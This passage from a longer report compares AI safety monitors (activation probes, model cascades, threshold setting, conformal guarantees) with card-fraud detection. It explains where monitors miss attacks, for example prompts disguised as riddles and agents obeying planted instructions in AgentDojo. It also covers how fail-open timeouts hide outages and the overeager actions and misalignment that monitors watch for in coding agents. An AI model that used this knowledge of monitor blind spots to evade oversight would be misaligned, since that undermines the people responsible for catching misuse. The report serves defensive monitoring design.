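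A service also has to move the activations to the probe and wait for its scores. Alfano and colleagues measured this for their cyber misuse probe, which is a little more complex than a linear probe because it keeps a running summary of earlier tokens. The monitored model ran on four GPUs, and users received each piece of text only after the probe had scored it.

With 64 users at once and the probe sharing one of the four processors, the service produced 4.8% less text, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The extra 97 milliseconds is about as long as Radar had to assess a whole payment. When the probe had a fifth processor to itself, output fell by only 0.6%. But the service was then using five processors to produce slightly less text than four had produced without a probe, so output per processor fell by about 20%, which makes sharing a processor cheaper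 for a service of this size.

Even so, a probe costs far less than having a second large model read everything. The probe's main limitation is that it needs access to the monitored model's activations. A company that rents someone else's model over the internet usually receives only text, so it has to use a text monitor or rely on the provider's probe.

### One threshold or two

A probe cheap enough to run on everything makes some mistakes that a larger monitor would avoid. A cascade uses the larger monitor only where the cheap score is high or uncertain. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind set two thresholds on a probe that scores prompts to the Gemini model for signs of cyber misuse. Their rule looks much like the choice that a payment firm makes between approving, reviewing and declining:

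| Probe's score | Gemini prompt | Card payment |
|---|---|---|
| At or below the lower threshold | Treat as harmless | Approve |
| Between the thresholds | Ask a larger model | Divert to further checks |
| At or above the upper threshold | Treat as harmful | Decline |

The payment column follows Stripe's description of Radar, which lets good payments through and either blocks risky ones or sends them for additional security checks. In the middle row, only the payment checks can produce new evidence, for example when the buyer enters a code sent to the cardholder's phone. The larger model reads the same prompt the probe has already scored, so it may interpret the prompt better but gets no new information about the person who wrote it.

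In Kramár and colleagues' tests, sending 8% of prompts to the larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone. This error rate combined misses and false positives, with extra weight on flags for ordinary traffic. The uncertainty around these results is wide. They also report beating Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost. If every prompt costs the same to check, sending 8% to Flash would cost about one twelfth as much as using Flash alone, and a cost of one fiftieth would mean sending only about 2%, so that result probably comes from different threshold settings.

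The proportions could also change on live traffic, because the test data contained many attacks and real traffic is mostly ordinary requests. Prompt length could matter too, since Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts do worse on long ones.

The upper threshold probably saves little money, because harmful prompts are rare and few prompts score high enough to skip the larger model. It mainly prevents the larger model from reversing the result when the probe scores a prompt as almost certainly harmful. But a harmless prompt with an unusually high score gets no further check. Anthropic's cascades instead send everything above a single threshold to the more expensive check.

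### What a cascade costs

Suppose the cheap check costs a fraction c of the costly one, and sends on a share e of the traffic. As a fraction of running the costly check on everything, the total cost is:

cost = c + e

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models, the smaller costing about a third as much per exchange as the larger. The smaller model ran on every exchange and passed about 10% of them to the larger one. The cascade therefore cost about 43% as much as running the larger model on every exchange (0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43), and the smaller model accounted for 77% of that cost.

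A designer should therefore look first for a cheaper initial check. Halving the price of the smaller model would reduce the cost from 0.43 to 0.27, while halving the share of outputs sent on would reduce it only to 0.38.

The cascade saved somewhat less than the formula predicts. It cost 5.4 times less than Anthropic's previous exchange classifier, but a newer large classifier, with better engineering around it, would have cut the cost by a factor of three without a cascade. The cascade itself therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.8, while the formula predicts 2.3. One possible reason is that the formula counts exchanges but the cost depends on tokens, so the cascade saves less if the exchanges it sends on are longer than average.

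Anthropic then replaced the smaller language model with a probe, which makes c almost zero. It ran this version as a shadow deployment on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe sent on 5.5% of the traffic, so the formula gives a cost of about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous cascade's 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report the same reduction.

| System | Computing cost, with the earliest at 100% | Share of live traffic refused |
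|---|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the computing used by the earliest monitor in the table, not of the computing used to run Claude. Cunningham and colleagues put the computing overhead of Anthropic's original published defence at 23%. If that figure also applies to the earliest monitor, the probe cascade adds less than 1% to the computing needed to serve the model.

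The cheapest system refused 0.050% of traffic, compared with 0.036% for the cascade it replaced. Its language model still cleared about 99% of the exchanges that the probe sent to it. There is no figure for how many of the refused exchanges were harmful, so the system's precision is unknown.

The saving does not seem to have weakened the defence. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the probe cascade and caused one serious failure, as defined in the earlier tests. At the previous cascade's failure rate, that many attempts would produce at most one failure about half the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the new system is stronger, but it is encouraging for a system that costs an eighth as much.

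A probe cascade can save more computation on stored test data than in live use. On the 7,000 attack exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade could beat the language model alone with a hundredth of the computation. The live system, which sent on 5.5% of traffic, used about an eighteenth.

### What the second check gives up

A cascade can use a cheap first check with many false positives, because a flag only triggers a second, more expensive check. But if the expensive check makes the final decision alone, it can't raise recall above that of the cheap check, because it never runs on events that the cheap check passed. It also lowers recall when it clears a harmful event that the cheap check flagged, which sometimes happens.

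Claude Code shows the size of this loss. Anthropic tested its quick check, which leans towards blocking, first alone and then together with the longer check that reasons about the command:

| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless commands blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data thefts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The quick check caught 93.4% of the real overeager actions, and 83% were still blocked after the longer check. The longer check therefore released about 11% of the dangerous actions that the quick check had caught (1 − 83/93.4), though this figure is rough because there were so few real cases. It released about 4% of the artificial data thefts.

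Suppose that an agent issues 10,000 harmless commands and 10 dangerous ones. The quick check alone would block 850 harmless commands and about 9.3 dangerous ones. Both checks together would block 40 harmless commands and about 8.3 dangerous ones. Adding the longer check avoids 810 mistaken refusals but lets through about one more dangerous command. Most users would accept that trade-off for routine programming. A company whose agent has access to a production database might prefer the quick check alone, despite far more refusals. Anthropic warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

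The longer check reads the same record as the quick check, with a different instruction at the end, so the server can reuse nearly all the work it did on that record. The main added cost is the written reasoning, which the model produces only for commands that the quick check has flagged.

Rules that let commands skip the monitor cut costs further, but the monitor then catches nothing in the commands they exempt. Claude Code users can write their own rules, and many had given the agent blanket permission to run commands or scripts so that they wouldn't face constant approval requests. If those rules applied in auto mode, the commands most able to do damage would skip the monitor. Anthropic therefore suspends the broad permissions it knows about when a user turns on auto mode, and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a program that formats code. The company says its list of broad permissions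 is bound to be incomplete.

### Combining monitors that make different mistakes

A system can lose less recall if it combines both scores instead of letting the second check overrule the first. How much this helps depends on whether the monitors make the same mistakes. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% will get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% will when they miss the same attacks.

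Cunningham and colleagues used the Spearman correlation to measure how similarly pairs of monitors ranked a set of attacks from most to least harmful. The two language models' rankings were more similar to each other than the probe's ranking was to the larger language model's. All three monitors were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. The language models process text, while the probe uses the activations of the model that is answering, which may reveal the real subject of a question even when the wording disguises it.

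Averaging the logits of the probe and the larger language model stopped more attacks than either did alone. This is better evidence that the two work well together than low agreement between them, because a monitor that scored at random would also have low agreement with any other. The combination also did better than averaging the two language models, at lower cost. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks they tested on, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they should, but nearly equal weights were best for the probe and the larger model.

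The production system calculates its final score for each exchange that the probe sends on in this way:

final logit = 0.55 × probe's logit + 0.45 × language model's logit

In two invented exchanges, a system refuses whenever the final logit is above 0. In the first, an attacker disguises a request for a weapon as a riddle. The language model scores it −1, which alone would have let it through, but the probe scores it +5, so the final logit is 2.3 and the system refuses. In the second, a student asks an ordinary chemistry question. The probe scores it +3, which alone would have led to a refusal, but the language model scores it −5, so the final logit is −0.6 and the student gets an answer.

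The language model reads only the exchanges that the probe sends on, so it misses any attack that the probe scores very low, even one that would be obvious from the text. The threshold for sending an exchange on therefore has to be low, which accounts for most of the remaining cost.

Alfano and colleagues also found that their probe caught many more harmful steps in agents' work than a general language model did, but raised more false alarms on honest programming. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while the three language models they tested flagged between 0% and 0.09%. The comparison is not quite even, because the probe scored every token and so had far more chances to make a mistake. Still, these results are good reasons to run the probe first and a language model afterwards, and not to give the language model a veto.

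Two monitors can also check different things. In Claude Code, a separate probe scans files and web pages before the agent reads them, and warns the agent when the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. The command monitor never receives that text and judges only what the agent then tries to do. An attacker has to get planted instructions past the probe and then get the agent to issue a harmful command that the command monitor allows.

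### When a monitor does not answer in time

A monitor with a deadline will sometimes miss it, so someone has to decide beforehand what happens then. Under Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025), if the issuing bank replies too late, the payment goes to Stand-In Processing, where the network decides on the bank's behalf, or to another provider the bank has named. Visa has a similar service to make sure that cardholders always get an answer. Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing* describes it as being as old as Visa's network.

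Stand-in processing decides whether to approve a payment by checking the card's security codes and applying spending limits, including a daily total. Banks must use it for all their Mastercard cards. They may set higher limits than Mastercard's defaults but not lower ones, so a cautious bank can't have the network refuse every payment during a breakdown. The bank is liable for whatever the network approves, which gives it a strong reason to keep its own systems running. Visa has since added a version that draws on the cardholder's past purchases. FF News reported Visa's estimate that this could reduce declines by up to 50% in some cases, so the fixed rules had probably been refusing many honest payments.

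AI companies can make a similar choice in advance. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software for running probes on live models, in which the operator sets a time limit for each probe. If a probe takes too long, the software can either continue the answer (failing open) or stop it (failing closed). Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors, and failing closed where unchecked output would be worse than a broken-off answer. After five failures in a row, the software logs a warning, reports a flag and stops enforcing the time limit. Khatri says it then waits as long as the probe takes, so a probe that had stopped working could presumably hold up the answer indefinitely.

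A slow check also delays more people in AI than in payments. A slow fraud check holds up one buyer, but AI servers process many users' requests together in a batch. Khatri notes that in vLLM, a widely used serving system, waiting for a probe on one request stalls every request in the batch.

The operator can avoid the wait by running the probe alongside the answer, but a slow probe will then fall behind. Khatri tested this on a laptop with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using a probe that took about twice as long per token as the model did. When the software discarded activations the probe couldn't process in time, the answers were no slower, but the probe scored only about half the tokens. When the software instead made the model wait for the probe, every token was scored, but the model's output rate fell by 53%. The figures would differ on a large service, but the operator would still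 have to choose between unscored tokens and slower answers.

Stand-in processing, which replaces the missing decision with a simpler one, is better than either failing open or failing closed. A cascade could do the same, although none of these sources describes it. If the language model fails to answer, the system could decide on the probe's score alone, with a stricter threshold until the language model recovers. A coding agent could continue to read and search files while the system holds commands that delete or send data. This would limit the damage roughly as a spending limit does, but it would be harder to design because commands, unlike payments, don't come with an amount.

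A backup can also hide the failure that triggered it. Stripe offers businesses fallback rules for when their own systems do not respond. It warns them not to treat approved payments as a sign that those systems are working, because the fallback rules may have approved the payments. An AI monitor that lets outputs through when it fails could mislead its operators in the same way, because they would see no flags whether the traffic was harmless or the monitor had stopped. Stripe records a reason with each decision, including whether the business's system timed out, and an AI company could do the same for every output its monitor failed to score.

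## Setting the threshold

A risk score has no effect until someone decides how high it must be before the system acts. The best threshold depends on how much harm false positives and misses cause.

### The cost rule

Suppose that blocking a harmless event costs C, letting a harmful one through costs L, and correct decisions cost nothing. If an event has probability p of being harmful, blocking it costs (1 − p) × C on average, and letting it through costs p × L. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p) × C is less than p × L, which rearranges to:

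p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a false decline costs a bank €10 and a missed fraud costs €90, the bank should decline any payment whose probability of fraud is above 10%, even though about nine in ten payments near that threshold are honest. Elkan (2001) derived a general version of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, with a separate cost for each combination of decision and truth. Multiplying every cost by the same number leaves the decisions unchanged, so only the ratios between the costs matter. The costs need not be in money. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

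The rule needs a real probability, and many scores are not probabilities. One common reason is that developers train monitors on far more harmful examples than live traffic contains. Elkan shows how to correct a probability for a new base rate, provided that nothing else about the harmful and harmless examples has changed. The correction is simplest in odds:

live odds = odds from the score × (odds of harm in live traffic ÷ odds of harm in training data)

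If a monitor is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that an output in that training data is harmful. If only one live output in 100,000 is harmful, the same score means a probability of about one in 1,000 that a live output is harmful. A company that compared the uncorrected 0.99 with its threshold would overstate the risk about a thousandfold.

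### Larger payments, lower thresholds

In card fraud, L depends on the payment. Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, set the cost of a missed fraud equal to the amount of the payment. They also charge a fixed cost for every flag, whether right or wrong, because someone has to investigate and call the cardholder. A correct flag therefore saves the amount minus the cost of the flag, and the threshold becomes:

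threshold = cost of a flag ÷ amount of the payment

With their example cost of €10 per flag, the thresholds are:

| Payment | Flag if the probability of fraud is above |
|---:|---:|
| €20 | 50% |
| €100 | 10% |
| €1,000 | 1% |
| €5,000 | 0.2% |

A company that used a single threshold of 10% for all payments would make two kinds of mistake. It would skip a €5,000 payment with a 5% chance of fraud, where the expected loss is €250, and spend €10 checking a €50 payment with a 15% chance, where the expected loss is €7.50. Payments below €10 are never worth checking, because the check costs more than the payment.

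In Elkan's example for card payments, refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraud gains $20 because it may prevent further fraud, and approving an honest payment earns 2% of the amount. The threshold is then 23% for a $50 payment and 3.8% for a $1,000 payment. It never falls below about 2%, however large the payment, because the profit lost by refusing an honest customer also grows with the amount.

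The amount may also understate the loss. *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud* (Showalter and Wu, 2019) cites a survey that put the company's cost at $2.40 per dollar of fraud, excluding the victim's losses. With that multiplier, the threshold for the €1,000 payment would fall from 1% to about 0.4%.

Costs can also change which model is best. Developers often compare models by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. In data from a large bank, Höppner and colleagues found that the model that saved the most money had the worst F1 score. Showalter and Wu found no correlation between F1 and savings in another set of payments. One likely reason is that F1 gives a €5 fraud the same weight as a €5,000 one.

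A company can vary the threshold according to what is at stake, even though an AI output, unlike a payment, has no amount. It could set a lower threshold for a coding agent that can reach a production database than for one confined to a test folder, and a lower one for questions about nerve agents than for questions about lock-picking.

### Ten million outputs a day

Suppose an AI service produces 10 million outputs a day, one in 100,000 is harmful, and the monitor's recall is 90%. The monitor flags 90 of the day's 100 harmful outputs. The number of harmless outputs that it flags with them depends on its false positive rate:

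| False positive rate | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | All flags | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4% | 90 | 40,000 | 40,090 | 0.2% |
| 0.05% | 90 | 5,000 | 5,090 | 1.8% |

Both rates are realistic. Anthropic measured 0.4% for the monitor in Claude Code, and its probe cascade against weapons-related misuse refused 0.05% of live traffic. Even at the lower rate, about 98 of every 100 flags are false. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

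With precision this low, a flag is a reason to investigate but is not proof of guilt. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* likewise states that a flag means the agent's actions need review and does not establish that the user broke a policy.

A monitor can raise far fewer alerts than this. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents examined tens of millions of trajectories in five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. That is about seven a day, which a small team could review. But the low count could mean that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed their misbehavior. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure the miss rate on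 open-ended real traffic. The 90% recall in the example is an assumption, as it would be in most real plans.

### When a miss costs a million dollars

In the example, a wrongful block costs $1 and a miss costs $1 million, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,000,001, or about one in a million. The average output has a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful, which is ten times the threshold. Letting it through costs $10 on average, while blocking it costs $1. The company should therefore block every output by default and let one pass only if the monitor's score puts its chance of being harmful at no more than a tenth of the average.

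This reverses the usual position in payments, where a purchase goes through unless something about it looks wrong. The daily costs show how much it demands of a monitor:

| Policy | Cost of misses | Cost of wrongful blocks | Total per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No monitor | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Block everything | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Recall 90%, false positive rate 0.4% | $10 million | $0.04 million | $10.04 million |
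| Recall 90%, false positive rate 0.05% | $10 million | $0.005 million | $10.005 million |
| Recall 99%, false positive rate 10% | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |

A monitor with 90% recall saves about $90 million a day compared with no monitor, but closing the service would save just as much. The monitor misses ten harmful outputs among the almost 10 million that pass, so an output that passes has about a one in a million chance of being harmful, which is the threshold. Cutting the false positive rate makes almost no difference because, at these prices, one missed harmful output costs as much as a million wrongful blocks. The monitor in the last row blocks a tenth of all harmless outputs, which would normally make a product unusable, but it costs a fifth as much as the others.

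For severe harms, a company should first raise recall and accept more false positives. It can limit these by applying the strict threshold only to subjects where severe harm is possible. Anthropic's broad block on biology requests to its Claude Fable 5 model seems to follow this logic.

The conclusion depends heavily on L, which should be the average loss from a missed output, not the worst case. If one missed output in 10,000 led to a disaster costing $10 billion, L would be $1 million. If only one in a million did, L would be $10,000, the threshold would be about one in 10,000, and the average output would pass easily. Whether the service blocks or passes outputs by default therefore depends on which figure it uses for L, and nobody can measure the chance that a dangerous answer leads to a disaster well enough to choose between the two.

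It is also hard to check how often passed outputs are harmful. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, reviewers would have to examine a random sample of about 3 million passed outputs and find none harmful.

### Harms without a price

Some people will object to putting a price on deaths. Because only the ratio of L to C matters, a company can instead ask how many harmless requests it would refuse in order to stop one harmful answer. Every threshold implies an answer to that question. A company that blocks at a probability of 1% is accepting 99 wrongful blocks for each harmful output it stops.

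A deeper objection is that the rule adds losses together, so a million refusals that each cost $1 count the same as one loss of $1 million. That is reasonable for small frauds that a bank can refund, but much less so for deaths. A company that doesn't want to add losses this way can instead set the highest miss rate it will accept and look for the monitor that meets that limit with the fewest false positives. The limit is still a judgment, but outsiders can examine it more easily than a guess about the cost of a disaster.

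Letting a company set its own ratio also creates a conflict of interest. It loses customers when it blocks too much, while people outside the company suffer most of the harm from a severe miss. A company that counted only its own losses would set the threshold too high.

### Thresholds set by the reviewers' time

When people check the flags, the threshold often depends on how many they can check. A bank whose investigators can make 100 calls a day will send them the 100 riskiest payments, regardless of the threshold the cost rule gives. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* therefore measures a monitor by the share of the k highest-scoring payments that are fraudulent.

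On one day in the chapter's simulated data, the top 100 payments included 26 of the 55 frauds left to find. Over a week, the top 100 contained an average of 29 frauds a day, about half of those available. The chapter also ranks cards instead of payments, because an investigator who calls a cardholder checks all the card's recent payments at once. In that ranking, 24 of the top 100 cards were compromised. An AI company whose reviewers read an account's recent history when they open a flag could similarly rank accounts.

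In the example with 5,090 flags a day, a team that could review 500 would find only about nine harmful outputs by choosing flags at random, so its success would depend mostly on how the flags are ranked.

Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) argue in *A new perspective on classification* that companies should rank by expected payoff instead of probability. A €2,000 payment with a 10% chance of fraud has an expected loss of €200, so it should come before a €50 payment with a 90% chance, which has an expected loss of €45. They also criticise the usual way of training fraud models, which gives equal weight to all events, including those no investigator will reach. Their method trains the model to get the top of the list right, and weights each place on the list by the chance that investigators will have time for it. It produced higher expected profit and precision than ordinary classification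 across a variety of data sets. For AI outputs, the equivalent would be to rank by probability times severity, so that a 1% chance of real help with a weapon comes before a 60% chance of an insult.

A team can't rank a full day's events until the day is over. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) deals with payments that arrive one at a time, so the inspector has to choose among them as they come. The inspector plans to review a fixed share of the expected number of payments. If twice as many arrive as expected, a fixed threshold produces about twice as many flags. The inspector then has to raise the threshold to keep to the planned number of reviews, although each payment is as risky as before. Review capacity is therefore a sensible basis for choosing what people review, but a poor one for deciding what the system blocks automatically.

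Sometimes review isn't worth its cost at any threshold. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, test fraud detectors for AI agents that spend money on their users' behalf. The median payment in the real traffic behind their benchmark was $0.007. They assume a human review costs $1, which is 143 times that amount. The formula that Höppner and colleagues use would therefore give a threshold of 143, which no probability can reach. Even at ten cents a review, the detectors cost 1.3 times as much to run as the payments they protected. The costs and the payments roughly balanced at a median payment of $0.05. Srivastava and Paul conclude that for tiny payments a person should examine an agent only after enough evidence has built up against it, and should never examine single payments.

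AI outputs, like small payments, often involve little money, but the cost of reviewing an output should be weighed against the harm it could do rather than its price. Paying someone $1 to read a suspicious exchange about nerve agents can be worthwhile even if the exchange sold for less than a cent.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Suppose a company decides to interrupt at most 1% of harmless answers. It could collect a sample of harmless answers and choose the threshold that flags 1% of them. The rate on new answers might still be higher, because the sample may happen to contain unusually low scores. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that accounts for this sampling error. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to answers while a model is still writing them.

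A second model, called the verifier, estimates after each step how likely the answer is to be safe. Subtracting that estimate from 1 gives a risk score. The system stops the answer the first time the score passes the threshold, which is the same for every step. The company sets the threshold as follows:

1. Collect n harmless answers from the same kind of traffic and have the verifier score every step.
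2. Record the highest score in each answer, because one high score is enough to stop it.
3. For each possible threshold, count the answers whose highest score is above it. Call this number k, and calculate (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1).
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the result is no higher than the target.

With 999 harmless answers and a target of 1%, k can be at most 9, because (9 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) is 1%. The threshold is then the tenth-highest of the 999 recorded scores.

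The added 1 stands for the next answer. If that answer is harmless, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of 1,000 made up of itself and the 999. It passes the threshold only if it ranks among the top ten, which has a probability of 1%. This result holds for any verifier. Even with a useless one, the company would keep its false positive rate to 1%, but it would catch hardly any harmful answers.

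The guarantee holds on average over all the samples that the company might have collected, so one unlucky sample can still produce a rate above 1%. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that keeps the rate below the target for all but a chosen small share of samples. It needs more data and usually a higher threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a formula for the smallest usable sample under a guarantee of this stricter kind. The table compares it with the smallest sample for the average guarantee:

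| Target false positive rate | Harmless examples for the average guarantee | Harmless examples for 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 5,990 |

These are bare minimums, at which the threshold equals the highest score in the sample. In one of Gao's tests, the sample had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a target of 10%. Gao therefore set no threshold. This meant there were no false alarms, but Gao warns against reporting that as a success.

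The main assumption is that the sample and the live traffic are exchangeable, meaning they differ only by chance. This assumption can be false from the start, or drift in the traffic can break it later. Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent meets instructions that an attacker has planted. Thresholds intended for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20%. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a rate of 18.7% or higher less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases almost certainly differed from the calibration cases.

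The guarantee also covers the traffic as a whole, not each part of it. In the same benchmark, one monitor had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks that used Slack. A company could meet its overall target while repeatedly interrupting one group of customers.

### One threshold against more complex monitors

Schirmer and colleagues compared their single threshold with e-valuators, which are more complex monitors. An e-valuator learns a separate estimator for each step and tests whether the whole history of scores looks more like a bad answer's or a good one's. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, gives results with the false positive rate limited to 20%. The two mathematics tests involved catching wrong solutions by Mistral 7B, a small open model, and by Claude Haiku 4.5.

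| Test | Recall: one threshold | Recall: e-valuator | Share complete at alarm: one threshold | Share complete at alarm: e-valuator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics, Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Single harmful exchanges | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Conversations with red-teamers | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The simple method did about as well in three of the four tests, and it raised the alarm earlier in both mathematics tests. In the fourth test, it caught far fewer harmful conversations. The verifier in that test was Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. For the single exchanges, Schirmer and colleagues instead used a model trained to judge unfinished text. A history of scores may help more when each score is weak. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that the quality of the signal limits how well a monitor can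 perform. When they replaced the mathematics verifier with the probabilities that Mistral assigned to its own words, recall fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false positive limit of 30%.

These results do not show which design is better for a large service. Schirmer and colleagues discuss no results for limits below 5%, which is a hundred times the 0.05% in the example above. Performance at 5% or 20% may be a poor guide to performance at 0.05%.

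The same method can limit misses instead of false positives. The company collects harmful answers and chooses the highest threshold that keeps the adjusted miss rate within the target. Schirmer and colleagues know of no other monitor for language models with such a guarantee. It suits a company that is unwilling to put a price on the harm and has set an acceptable miss rate instead. But in their tests, a low miss rate brought many false alarms, especially with Claude Haiku 4.5. The guarantee also requires at least 99 harmful examples for a target of 1%. These examples must resemble future harmful answers, and they won't if an attacker deliberately looks for new methods.

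### What the area under the curve hides

Developers often use AUROC to summarise how well a monitor ranks harmful events above harmless ones. This measure covers every possible threshold, including thresholds no company would use, such as those with false positive rates of 30% or 60%.

Monitors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of harmful outputs at a low false positive rate. In a hypothetical example, one monitor ranks 90% of harmful outputs above every harmless one and places the rest at random. A second ranks every harmful output above 95% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 5%. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the first catches about 90% of harmful outputs and the second catches none.

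Real monitors can come close to this. One of Gao's probes on AgentDojo had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts. With the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once in ten attempts. It also raised no false alarms, so the misses were partly due to a threshold that was too high for the test cases, and the sample was small. In a larger test, on requests where a lot was at stake for the user, a monitor that combined a probe with the text had an AUROC of 0.96 but caught only 64% with the threshold set for the same false alarm rate.

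The detector with the higher AUROC can even be the worse choice. Alfano and colleagues compared their cyber misuse probe with three language models on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests. The probe had the highest AUROC, but all three language models did better at false positive rates below 10%. At the stricter of two settings, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones, while the model GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2% and flagged 0.27%.

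If those rates held for the service with 10 million outputs a day, the probe would catch about five more harmful outputs and flag about 173,000 more harmless ones. Under the cost rule, the probe would be the better choice only if a miss were more than about 32,000 times as bad as a wrongful block. The AUROC does not show this trade-off. The harmless requests came from a test meant to provoke mistaken refusals, so the false-positive rates would probably be lower for both in real use.

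A more useful report gives recall at false positive rates the company can tolerate, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Measuring rates that low takes many harmless examples. At the stricter setting, none of the three language models flagged any of the 3,217 harmless coding sessions. Alfano and colleagues point out that the true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.12%, which would mean 12,000 false flags a day in the example.

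### One budget for all the detectors

Monitors often combine several detectors, and setting each one's threshold separately can make the overall review rate much higher than any single detector's. Srivastava and Paul found that allowing each of the seven detectors in Agentic Commerce Bench to flag 10% of honest traffic produced a review rate of 47%. If the detectors' mistakes had been unrelated, the rate would have been 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, so the mistakes overlapped little.

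Srivastava and Paul instead combined the scores and set one threshold for the combined score. With a 10% limit on the false positive rate, the system flagged 6.5% of honest sessions in the test. Recall across all fraud types was 26% with a 1% limit, 44% with either a 5% or a 10% limit, and 69% with a 20% limit. Recall is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate.

The system could not detect some frauds at any tolerable limit. With the 10% limit, it did no better than chance on eight of the benchmark's twenty kinds of fraud. In one of the eight, a genuine seller charges 15% to 70% more than the quoted price. Honest prices in the data also move by that much, so price doesn't distinguish these sellers from honest ones. Srivastava and Paul estimate that lowering the threshold to catch more of them would mean refusing about a fifth of honest traffic.

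False positives also accumulate when a monitor checks a task repeatedly. Gao calculates that a monitor with a 5% false positive rate per step would wrongly flag 40% of harmless ten-step tasks if its mistakes at different steps were unrelated. The true figure could be from 5% to 50%, depending on how often the mistakes fall on the same tasks. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by the share of whole harmless trajectories that the monitor flags, since a single false flag can interrupt a session. Using the highest-score step in conformal risk control serves the same purpose.

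### Scores that are too coarse

Sometimes no threshold gives the rate a company has chosen. The language models that Alfano and colleagues tested returned whole numbers from 0 to 100, and many events received the same number. Suppose 0.02% of harmless outputs score above 90 and another 0.3% score exactly 90. A threshold just above 90 flags 0.02% of them, and a threshold just below 90 flags 0.32%. A company that wanted 0.05%, or 5,000 false flags a day in the example, has to choose between 2,000 and 32,000.

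Srivastava and Paul tried to block no more than 1% of honest sessions, but so many honest sessions shared the highest score that the only threshold certain to stay below 1% would have blocked nothing. They allowed the system to exceed the limit, and in three repetitions it blocked 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5% of honest sessions.

The simplest remedy is a finer score. Schirmer and colleagues use the probability that Llama Guard assigns to the verdict "safe", which can take almost any value between 0 and 1, instead of asking it for a rating. If only whole numbers are available, a company could average several ratings or use a second detector to order the tied events. It could also flag a random tenth of the outputs that score exactly 90, which would bring the false positive rate to 0.05%. Random selection is acceptable for choosing what people review but hard to defend for automatic blocking, because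 two users who sent the same request could get different treatment.

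## Responding to a flag and limiting the cost of false positives

The system's response to a score above the threshold determines how much harm a false positive does. An honest buyer loses half a minute if asked to enter a code, but may give up on the purchase or go to another shop if the bank declines the card.

### Four responses to a payment

In the €80 headphones example, the bank can approve the payment, decline it, or ask for more proof, usually a code sent to the buyer's phone or a confirmation in the bank's app. The shop can also hold the order while someone checks it, which works for headphones that are still in the warehouse but not for a film that starts playing at once.

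Having a milder response available changes the best thresholds. Suppose that a missed fraud costs the shop €80. Wrongly declining an honest buyer costs €8 on average in lost profit. Asking for a code costs only €0.80 per honest buyer, because few of them give up, and it stops nine frauds in ten. (All these figures are invented.) If the shop could only approve or decline, it should decline whenever the probability of fraud was above 9%. With the code available, the cheapest responses are:

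| Probability of fraud | Cheapest response |
|---:|---|
| Below 1.1% | Approve |
| 1.1% to 47% | Ask for a code |
| Above 47% | Decline |

The shop now checks many more payments and refuses far fewer. Similarly, an AI company that can respond mildly can act on weaker suspicions than one that can only refuse.

### The cost of false declines

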